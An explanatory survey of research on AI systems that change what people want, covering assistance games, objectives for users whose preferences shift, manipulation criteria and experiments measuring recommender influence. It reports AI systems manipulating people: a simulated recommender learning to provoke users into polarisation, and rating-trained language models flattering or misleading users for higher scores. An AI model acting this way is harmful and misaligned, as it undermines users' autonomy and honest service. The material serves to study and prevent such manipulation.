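Russell replied that an agent would become certain of something so wrong only if its prior gave the truth a probability of zero. He added that an agent whose goal was 0.1% off would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values. The post concludes that the two disagree about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

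Armstrong's heroin example suggests that an agent could reach the wrong conclusion about what people want even if its prior over goals is broad enough to include the right one. If the agent assumes that people never act against their own interests, it will treat every relapse as further evidence that addicts want the drug. Russell's reply therefore needs a broad prior over how people behave as well as over what they want.

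### Preferences that move

All of these arguments assume that $\theta$ stays the same. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets it change. In each of $T$ rounds, the person sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The sequence of preferences can be anything, but it is fixed before the first round, so the assistant can't influence it.

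The researchers measure *regret*, the difference between what the pair earned and what the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would have earned. Under their condition, they give efficient algorithms that guarantee a fraction $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of that best total, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than $T$. The person has to follow an algorithm too, which is a lot to ask of a user.

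They prove two separate limits. One is computational and applies even when the sequence is fixed in advance. For any fraction above $1 - 1/e$, no efficient algorithm can keep the shortfall polynomial in the size of the game and growing no faster than $T^{1-\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta > 0$, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

The other limit applies when an opponent chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. Suppose there are $N \ge 3$ possible preferences and the person has $M$ possible actions, where $1 < M < N$. Then there are games in which every learning algorithm has a regret of at least

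$$\frac{M-1}{2M+2}\,T.$$

For example, suppose that each round a person wants tea, coffee or juice but has only two bells to ring, and that the person and the assistant together earn 1 point whenever the assistant brings the right drink. Over $T$ rounds, at least one of the three drinks is wanted in at most a third of the rounds. A fixed code that assigns one bell to each of the other two drinks would therefore have earned at least $\tfrac23 T$ points.

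During the game, however, the opponent can always find a drink that the pair will get right at most half the time. If they get tea right more than half the time, one bell must make the assistant bring tea more than half the time. If they also get coffee right more than half the time, the other bell must do the same for coffee. Neither bell then brings juice more than half the time, so the opponent picks juice. The pair can expect to earn at most $\tfrac12 T$, and their regret is at least $\tfrac16 T$. With nine actions and ten preferences, the lower bound on regret is $0.4T$.

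This is a worst case, since people's preferences don't normally change in the way that most confuses their assistant. It also relies on the person having fewer signals than preferences. The theorem shows that, without further assumptions about how preferences respond, the guarantee can't cover every case in which a system influences what people want. It doesn't show that assistance fails in all of them.

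Low regret wouldn't rule out steering either, because regret measures success by the preferences people end up with. Suppose an assistant finds tea easier to make and gradually turns a coffee drinker into a tea drinker. If it brings her the drink she wants in every round, its regret is zero. The assistant would gain nothing by forging her answers if her preferences were fixed, but here it has changed her preferences.

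## Deciding which influence on a person is legitimate

An assistant that gets a coffee drinker to prefer tea can then give her what she wants by bringing her tea. Most people would object if it did this to make its task easier. But people also pay teachers and therapists to change them, so a designer can't simply forbid a system to change what its users want, and has to specify which changes are acceptable.

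Two invented cases can help test a criterion for legitimate influence. Mira finds statistics dull but has to pass an exam, so she signs up with a tutoring program. It sets her hard problems, and she rates the first lessons badly. Two months later she enjoys the subject and gives every lesson top marks. Tom writes short stories and asks a writing assistant for criticism, but it praises every draft. Two months later he wants only praise and gives the assistant top marks. Both systems changed what a user wanted and got better ratings as a result. A good criterion should classify the tutoring program's influence as legitimate and the writing assistant's as illegitimate.

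### Reward functions that change

In an assistance game, nothing the assistant does can alter $\theta$, which stands for what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, $\theta$ is the person's current state of mind, and each state of mind has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The system's action $a_t$ can affect both the state of the world $s$ and the state of mind:

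$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Here $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues define the person's reward function as what the best available learning method would infer from them in that state of mind. Such a method may pick up temporary conditions. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast will seem not to like breakfast. The model does not specify which of these shifts count as real changes in preference.

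To say that a system has influenced someone, we need something to compare her with. Carroll and colleagues use the *no-action baseline*, which is how her state of mind would have developed if the system had always done nothing. A policy $\pi$ influences her over $H$ steps if

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. This baseline moves, because people change without any help. A system that stops somebody from growing out of an opinion is therefore influencing her too, even though she stays the same.

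Comparing a person with the baseline can show whether they were influenced, but not whether the influence was legitimate. Mira would probably still find statistics dull without the tutor, and Tom would probably still want criticism without the assistant, so the definition treats the two cases alike. It can also be unclear what counts as inaction, since a news site has to show its readers something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranked posts by readers' votes would probably show it, but they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

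### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob is the user whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to his original views. His two reward functions are:

| | Bob with his original views | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| System leaves him alone | 10 | −100 |
| System shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

The best policy by his original views is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but the best policy by his new views is always to show them, even if he stops being one. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

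Suppose the designer tries to avoid taking sides by having Bob judge each moment as he experiences it. This objective, *real-time reward*, is roughly what recommender systems maximise when they add up a user's clicks over time. Formally, it is

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H).$$

The first conspiracy theory is scored according to Bob's original views, and the rest according to his new views. Over two steps, the system gets 0 points for showing him theories and 20 for leaving him alone, so it leaves him alone. Over three steps, it gets 100 for showing him theories and 30 for leaving him alone, so it converts him.

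If the original Bob may adjust his ratings to get the outcome he wants, so may the converted Bob, and each could keep responding to the other with more extreme ratings forever. This is a problem for anyone who defends the result by saying that the numbers must be wrong, and that Bob should have rated the first theory far below −100 if he really hated the idea of spending years as a conspiracy theorist.

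A system that maximizes real-time reward can act against a person's wishes even when she never changes her mind about what it should do. Suppose she rates being left alone at 5 and an interruption at 0. After an interruption she is in a more generous mood, and rates being left alone at 25 and another interruption at 20. In both moods she prefers to be left alone, by 5 points. The system still interrupts her at every step except the last, because it earns 20 for interrupting her in the generous mood and only 5 for leaving her alone in the original one. This objective treats a point given in one mood as worth the same as a point given in another, but her preferences in either mood don't support that.

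### Why the original preferences are no cure

Another natural idea is to judge everything by the preferences the person had at the start, so that the system gains nothing from giving her new ones. Designers do something like this when they learn a reward function from a user once and then train a system to maximise it. This works for Bob as long as he starts with his original views.

If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers ask him, the system's best policy is to keep showing him theories, although he would return to his original views if left alone. If something else changed his mind, the system would change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again every month might not help, because he would sincerely repeat the preference that the system had maintained. Similarly, a therapy chatbot might learn its goal from a patient who approves of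 his own unhealthy habits of thought, and then encourage them after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

An AI that optimises a person's original preferences can also push the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and name its main character after him. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, and his AI assistant could motivate him to, but he will hate being a poet once he is one.

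Judged by Derek's original reward function, the assistant should turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him, even though he then rates each step at −10. It would do the same if he rated each step at −10,000, because it ignores the ratings he gives as a poet. Some people would say the assistant is right to take his greatest ambition seriously. Carroll and colleagues mark the policy as undesirable, but they describe such verdicts as their own and expect some readers to disagree.

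### Eight objectives

The designer of any objective for people who change has to choose which reward function to evaluate each step with. Adding the person's state of mind to the description of the world doesn't avoid this choice, because the designer still has to decide which state of mind to use for the evaluation. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. In the table below, Bob starts with his original views and the system plans at least three steps ahead, except under myopic reward.

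| Objective | What the system maximises | What it does to Bob | What it does to Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Reward at each step, as judged at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Pays the system to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Reward over all steps, as judged at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step | Ignores every earlier view |
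| Initial reward | Reward over all steps, as judged at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Can lock people in or make them miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Reward at each step, as the person would have judged it then without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Can't help people develop better views than they would have had anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided that preferences develop as they would have without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Forbids welcome changes too |
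| Myopic reward | Reward at the current step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Makes the system less capable and still allows some influence |
| Privileged reward | Reward over all steps, as judged by one chosen reward function | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | No single total: the system looks for a policy that every reward function rates at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Any one reward function can veto a change |

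Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people. Even over a single step, it favours converting Bob, because the converted Bob gives the conspiracy theory 100 points in retrospect, while the original Bob would have given only 10 for being left alone. The assistant encourages Derek to write until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he becomes ambitious again in time to approve of his years as a poet. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate a reply after reading it. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering or misleading them.

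Natural shifts reward is meant to prevent lock-in by letting the judge develop as the person would have without the system. This doesn't help Derek, because without the system he would never become a poet and find out that he hates it, so the ambitious Derek remains the judge throughout.

The two cautious objectives leave both men alone, but often they allow the system to do nothing else. Constrained real-time reward forbids any departure from the no-action baseline, and in most of the examples this leaves inaction as the only option. ParetoUD is more permissive in principle. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if

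$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \ge E_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

and then looks for a policy that can't be improved by one reward function without being worse by another. Influence is allowed if every reward function the person could have agrees that it does no harm. But Bob's original reward function gives −100 for each conspiracy theory and 10 for each step without one, so it vetoes every policy that ever shows him one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing except inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

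When ParetoUD does allow influence, the result can be odd. In another of the paper's examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD allows this because the whole course of events scores higher than inaction under each of his possible reward functions. But he now rates each day at −5, and he would have rated it at −1 if left alone. ParetoUD never compares those two numbers because they come from different reward functions.

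None of the eight settles the cases of Mira and Tom by itself. Both the tutor and the flatterer score well on real-time reward if the system plans far enough ahead. Using each person's original preferences would protect Tom from flattery, but it would also make Mira's tutor drop the hard problems. Privileged reward gives the right answer in both cases only if the designer chooses Mira's later view and Tom's earlier one, and to do that the designer must already know which change was legitimate.

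### The same numbers in a different story

Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula of this kind can work everywhere. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, a nudge is worth −100 to her and being left alone is worth 10. Once exercise has given her energy, a nudge is worth 100 and being left alone is worth −100. When she has energy, she also wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired, although she knows she won't welcome it then.

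These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects. Under any rule based only on the numbers, the system must either convert Bob and nudge Diana or leave both alone. Many people would want it to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, which no such rule allows.

One could reply that Diana should be left alone too, because nudging her after she has said no is paternalistic, and that a single rule would then fit both cases. One could also object that the model leaves out something important, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true. Carroll and colleagues accept that missing information is part of the problem, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant and express it as rewards. Other researchers have proposed particular kinds of information to add.

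### What people want to want

Someone may enjoy a television programme and wish she didn't. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call such a preference about one's own preferences a *meta-preference*. People also have wishes about what they will like in future. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. People also care how their preferences change. Someone may be happy to be persuaded by a friend but not by an advertiser.

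Some earlier repairs try to remove a system's incentive to change preferences or penalise unnatural shifts in them, including the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and his co-authors. Ashton and Franklin criticise these repairs because some users welcome the changes a recommender causes, and a causal diagram can't show which changes are welcome. They also point out that a system can do wrong by leaving preferences as they are. A recommender that never showed the mushroom-hater a mushroom recipe would trap him in a taste he wants to lose.

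This criterion separates the two test cases well. Mira would probably have liked to enjoy statistics, since she had to study it anyway. Tom asked for criticism because he wanted to write better, and would hardly have chosen to stop wanting it. The criterion also suggests why Bob and Diana seem different. Diana may wish, even on the sofa, that she liked exercise, while Bob has no wish to be a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions score what the system does and not how one reward function changes into another.

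A system could ask a person whether she accepts an influence. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content before they watch it. If a recommender could predict how a video would change a user's tastes, it could tell her and let her decide whether to watch. It could also show her the tastes it has inferred, so that a user who had watched a few 1970s musicals could say they were a passing whim.

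Meta-preferences are usually more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But a system that needs permission to change people's preferences has a reason to change their meta-preferences first. The assistant could spend a month persuading Tom that serious artists ignore criticism, and then ask whether he would like more praise. Ashton and Franklin admit that their proposal makes this kind of manipulation harder but may not prevent it, and they don't know how easy the manipulation would be.

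### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

A designer can look at the system and its methods instead of asking what the person wants. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. One way to find such incentives is to look for control incentives in a causal diagram. But developers may have trained both the tutor and the writing assistant on their users' later ratings, and then both would have the same incentive. Manipulation also doesn't require an incentive. A language model can learn to manipulate people by imitating text from the internet, even if manipulation doesn't increase its reward. Identifying incentives is more useful for prevention, because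 a designer can often remove them before the system harms anyone.

An incentive may also have no effect, for instance if the system had too little training to discover it. The researchers therefore define intent separately, without assuming that the system has a mind. A system intends to influence someone if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect the person and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. If Tom grew suspicious of compliments and the assistant switched to subtler praise, that would be evidence of intent. By this test, however, a good tutor also has intent, since it would find a new approach if Mira stopped responding to the old one. The flatterer may have none if it learned only a fixed habit of praising everything.

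Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. It matters because people can't consent to influence they don't notice, and can't easily resist it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. It measures the effect by how far users' beliefs shift, but a shift alone doesn't show manipulation, since a statistics lesson should change beliefs too.

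Testing for covertness gives the right answer for Mira and Tom as described. Mira knows that the tutor is trying to teach her, while Tom doesn't know that the assistant would have praised anything. But a tutor may have good reasons to hide its methods, such as when it disguises practice as a game. And Tom might realise that the praise means nothing but still enjoy it so much that it changes him. Ashton and Franklin think that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and understand how it works. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

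Influence is also hard to measure. Asking people whether a system changed their minds may prompt them to say yes, and even the system's designers may not understand what it is doing.

Harm seems closest to what people care about. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. By this standard the flatterer harms Tom if he would otherwise have become a better writer, and the tutor doesn't harm Mira. But someone has to judge whether Tom is better off, and Tom now thinks he is. The definition also needs a baseline. Comparing people with how they were at the start would count ordinary learning as harm, which is one reason to use a baseline that changes over time.

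Not all manipulation is clearly harmful. Changing the default on an organ-donor form can greatly increase the number of registered donors by exploiting people's tendency to leave defaults alone. Some people would call this beneficial manipulation because it may save lives, while others would say that bypassing someone's judgement is itself harmful. If the second view is right, a designer has to consider how a change happened as well as its outcome for the person.

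### Whether the person did the reasoning

With a criterion based on process, we can judge a change in someone's preferences legitimate without deciding whether the new preference is better. This is useful because the answer to that question usually depends on whether we judge by the old preference or the new one. The criterion depends mainly on whether the person took an active part in the change and whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

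Mira chose the tutor, worked through the problems herself and could check each answer. She could have stopped after any lesson. She came to like statistics partly because she understood it, and she could explain what she liked about it. Tom also chose his assistant and could have stopped using it. But he chose it to get criticism, and it gave him praise without reasons he could examine. The praise also made it harder for him to notice that something was wrong, because it made him less inclined to seek a harsher opinion, which was the obvious way to find out.

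Agreeing at the beginning isn't enough to make an influence legitimate, since a person can freely attend the first meeting of a group that later isolates her from her friends and wears down her resistance. A person doesn't always have to be able to stop the influence either, since a patient can properly consent to an operation that the surgeon can't abandon halfway. In many real cases, the person is neither forced nor really in charge, as when someone watches whatever a video site plays next and a month later is devoted to sailing.

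A system can also violate this standard by preventing a legitimate change. If Tom had begun to wonder whether his stories needed more work, an assistant that reassured him every time would interfere with his reasoning, even though his opinion of the stories stayed the same.

The criterion rules out some changes that nearly everybody would welcome. For example, it would rule out a video that secretly removed its viewers' prejudices. A designer who accepts the criterion gives up such benefits in return for protection against systems whose makers are wrong about what counts as an improvement.

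### People who change their minds unprompted

To apply this criterion, a designer has to know why somebody changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, show how hard that is even when no system is trying to change anyone. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Every session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice, with the details in a different order each time.

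Among the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions, answers to the same comparison changed about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. The answers were least stable when the patients' advantages were hardest to weigh against each other. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the trend was modest.

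Participants who gave stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the study went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. An AI that makes such decisions for them should follow their later answers in the first case and their earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, can't settle which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

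When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions over about two weeks, so the results are weak evidence about doctors or about changes over years. But they do show that when a user changes her mind, a designer can't assume the system caused it. The designer needs to know how much similar people change without the system, and even that won't show whether a particular change was reasoned or careless.

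### Limits on how a system may change someone

A designer who can't find one correct objective could instead set limits on influence and let the system do its best within them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose this on the grounds that people form their preferences partly by using things, including AI systems, so a system can't avoid having some effect. They think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice. In their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, subject to five constraints:

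- *Inner coherence*: it should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end of the period, she should not regret what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: it should not change her preferences too much or too fast, compared with some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
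- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance $d$ between the person's average state of mind at time $t$ under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(E_\pi[\theta_t],\, E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}.$$

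The budget $B$ limits the total change and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the change at any one time. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss changes that cancel out, as the riggability test can. For example, if $\theta$ is a user's position on a left-right scale, a system that is equally likely to push her far to the left or far to the right may leave her average position unchanged.

The constraints have to work together. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he approves of his conversion, so reflective endorsement alone would allow it. Bounded influence could rule it out because the change is so large, and epistemic integrity could do so because the theories are false. Epistemic integrity also helps with Tom if the assistant makes factual claims, for instance that a magazine is likely to accept his story, but it helps less if the assistant only calls the story beautiful.

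Mira changed a lot too, so a strict budget measured from the no-action baseline might stop her tutoring program. Kanwal and Tran therefore let the baseline depend on the setting, and in education they suggest comparing the program with a human tutor. Mira's program would then pass if it changed her about as much as a good teacher would have.

Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when a person's path already contains harm, as with addiction, discrimination or violence, and say that intervention may be needed in such cases to preserve the person's agency. For example, a man who gambles away his wages every month would go on gambling if a system did nothing. Under the no-action baseline, his gambling therefore counts as the natural course, and any serious attempt to help him counts as influence to be limited.

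If the designer instead uses a good addiction counsellor as the baseline, the system may do as much as the counsellor would. But the designer then has to decide what a good counsellor would do, and which users need one. A betting company could choose a very different baseline than the man's family would. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the budget or the measure of distance, and describe them as partly moral choices that designers should state openly.

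## Measuring how a recommender system changes its users

Whichever baseline a designer chooses, she still has to measure how far her system moves people away from it. Most attempts to do this involve recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that a website shows each user. Websites keep detailed records of what users click on, but those records alone can't show whether a system has changed anyone.

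### What clicks leave open

Suppose the users of a video site clicked on 20% of the sailing videos it recommended in January and 40% in June. The system may have got better at choosing sailing videos that people like. The recommended videos may also have made people keener on sailing, or people may have become keener for some other reason, such as a televised race. Ashton and Franklin point out that when a system keeps retraining on its users' behaviour, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about them or changed them.

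Users with identical click records can have different preferences. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender can't tell them apart, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics.

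An evaluator can separate the three explanations for the sailing videos by adding two things to the log. She can reserve a few places in every feed for videos chosen at random, so that the system's skill at choosing makes no difference there. She can also give a randomly selected comparison group a feed without personal recommendations. With made-up click rates, the results might look like this:

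| What happened | Videos the system chose | Videos chosen at random | Videos chosen at random, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system got better at choosing | 20% to 40% | Stays at 10% | Stays at 10% |
| A televised race made people keener | 20% to 40% | 10% to 20% | 10% to 20% |
| The recommendations made people keener | 20% to 40% | 10% to 20% | Stays at 10% |

The ordinary log contains only the first column of numbers, which is the same in all three cases.

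Clicks on random videos still measure behaviour, and somebody may click on a sailing video out of habit. The evaluator should also survey people outside the feed, before and after, about what they like. The survey may itself affect the answers, but she can allow for this by giving the same survey to the comparison group. The comparison group may also not be fully separate, which is a harder problem. If the site's recommendations lead people to make more sailing videos or talk about sailing with friends, everyone's tastes may shift, and the comparison will underestimate the effect.

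### Predicting a shift before launch

An experiment on users can detect a harmful shift in their preferences only after it has begun. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using existing records to predict such shifts before a company launches a new recommender. Micah Carroll, who led this work, later led the comparison of eight objectives for people whose preferences change.

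In their model, the system repeatedly shows the user a *slate*, which is a short list of items, and she picks one. A list of numbers $x$ describes each item, and another list $u$ describes her preferences. The item's value to her is $u^\top x$, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The method also needs a *choice model*, a rule that connects preferences to clicks. In the experiments, she picks item $x$ from slate $s$ with probability proportional to

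$$P(x \text{ in } s)\; e^{\beta u^\top x},$$

where the first factor is how common the item is in the slate. This is a form of Boltzmann rationality, and $\beta$ again measures how reliably she picks what she likes best.

The next step is to train a neural network on past slates and clicks. From a user's history up to time $t$, the network estimates how probable each possible set of preferences is at the next step. The choice model then converts these estimates into a prediction of her next click:

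$$P(x_{t+1} \mid \text{history}, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u \mid \text{history}).$$

Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the clicks. The data doesn't need to include people's preferences, because the network learns whichever preferences best explain their behaviour. Since the records show how people's clicks changed after different slates, the network also learns how slates change preferences.

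To evaluate a new recommender, the designers run it on simulated users. The recommender produces a slate, the network predicts a click, and the computer adds both to the history and repeats the process. After many runs, the designers can estimate how people's preferences would develop. The estimate is more trustworthy if the records come from several different recommenders, because the new one will produce histories unlike those in the records.

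The designers must then decide whether the predicted shift is worrying. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad shifts. They list a few *safe shifts*, which they trust not to be especially harmful, and measure how far the prediction departs from them:

$$D = \sum_t E\big[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks under the new recommender, $u_t$ represents her predicted preferences, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ represents the preferences she would have had after a safe shift. If she picks a video worth 0.9 by her predicted preferences but only 0.2 by her safe ones, that step adds 0.7 to the distance.

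They use two standards of safety. The first is that her preferences stay as they were at the start. The second is the "natural" shift, which they would ideally define as how her preferences would develop if she could see everything available and had full control over the process. Nobody is in that position, so they substitute the preferences she would develop if the slates were random.

Finally, they build both standards into the recommender's objective. The recommender maximises the sum of three values for each item she picks: its value judged by her current, initial and natural preferences. It therefore gains little by giving her a new taste and then satisfying it.

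### Results on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A direction on a circle represented each user's preferences, and all users started near 130°. Users with preferences around 80° or 270° chose more reliably, which made them easier to satisfy. Users also tended to drift towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each.

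A recommender that planned ahead drove users far from where they started and gathered them in one small region. A myopic recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree. The table shows the average total value of the items that people picked, with each recommender trained directly on the simulated users:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
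|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with safe shifts in the objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning ahead, with safe shifts in the objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary planning recommender scores best on users' current preferences, which is roughly what a website measures as engagement. But judged by the preferences users started with, its items are worthless on average. The new objective largely corrects this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, although it is about 30% for the planning recommender.

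In practice, designers would have to train and evaluate the recommender with the learned network instead of the true users. When the researchers did this, the network still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it greatly overestimated the value of the ordinary one's items. It predicted that they would be worth 1.48 by people's natural preferences, when they were worth −1.83. For the recommender with the new objective, it predicted 4.41 and the true value was 4.43. A designer could use the method to compare two recommenders, but it may greatly underestimate the harm from the worse one.

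The method also depends on the choice model. Suppose a user picks the better of two equally common items 73% of the time, which fits a difference in value of 1 and a $\beta$ of 1. A month later she picks it 88% of the time. Her preference may have doubled in strength, or her $\beta$ may have doubled, meaning that she picks what she likes more reliably. Both explanations predict the same clicks, because the choice probability depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value.

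The researchers tried one incorrect choice model, and the estimates were still nearly as good as possible. They also found that worse choice models predicted clicks less accurately, so designers can use click predictions to check their model. This check doesn't help when two explanations fit the clicks equally well, as in the example. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planning recommender would manipulate people, so the results aren't evidence of how often this happens on real websites.

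### A recommender that learns to provoke

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions to increase its long-term engagement. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, the same training would have taught it to recommend something else if its recommendations hadn't affected users' later preferences. This test detects whether influence on users shaped the policy, which measuring their opinions can't do. However, it requires a world where recommendations don't affect anyone, which in practice means a simulation.

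In their own simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 probability of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Each time she sees a right-wing article, she becomes more likely to click on left-wing articles, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

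A rough calculation shows how provoking her can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article makes her 0.05 more likely to click on left-wing ones. Showing her one loses 0.3 clicks on average, since she would have been more likely to click on a left-wing article. If 20 articles remain, the provocation gains one click later, which more than makes up for the loss, but if only five remain, it gains just 0.25. A recommender that maximizes clicks would therefore provoke her early.

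The recommender learned to do roughly that. For most of the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles to identify their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles until about halfway through, and mainly left-wing ones after that. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and used the same strategy on users who weren't in its training data. It mostly showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, what they already liked.

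This strategy did surprisingly little better than a simple rule that chose articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had received the most clicks per article. The simple rule sometimes polarised people too, but only by chance. Yet when the researchers retrained the recommender several times, it repeatedly learned the provocative strategy. A platform therefore can't assume that its recommender will avoid polarising users just because a harmless alternative works almost as well.

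The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, and they describe it as greatly simplified. Real people don't reliably react to opposing views this way. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites one field experiment in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation and another in which it reduced polarisation. The simulation is good evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm can find a way to manipulate people if one exists, but not that this particular way exists in real people.

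A platform's owner could also manipulate people's opinions on purpose. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage such manipulation, to show that it is feasible. An outsider who measured only the users' opinions couldn't tell such a system from one that polarised people to get more clicks.

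### When people come to like what they see

A recommender may change people without planning anything. In Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, each person's preferences are an arrow $p_t$ of length 1, and each item is another such arrow $q_t$. The person's rating of the item is $p_t^\top q_t$, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After she sees the item, her preferences become

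$$p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\, q_t,$$

shortened to length 1 again. The number $\eta$ measures how easily she changes. She moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes.

If the system repeatedly shows her the same item, the tangent of the angle between her preferences and the item is divided by $1 + \eta$ each time. Suppose the angle starts at 80°, so that she rates the item at 0.17, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After 30 showings, the angle is about 18° and she rates the item at 0.95. The system could therefore get excellent ratings with almost no information about her, as long as it started with something she liked a little.

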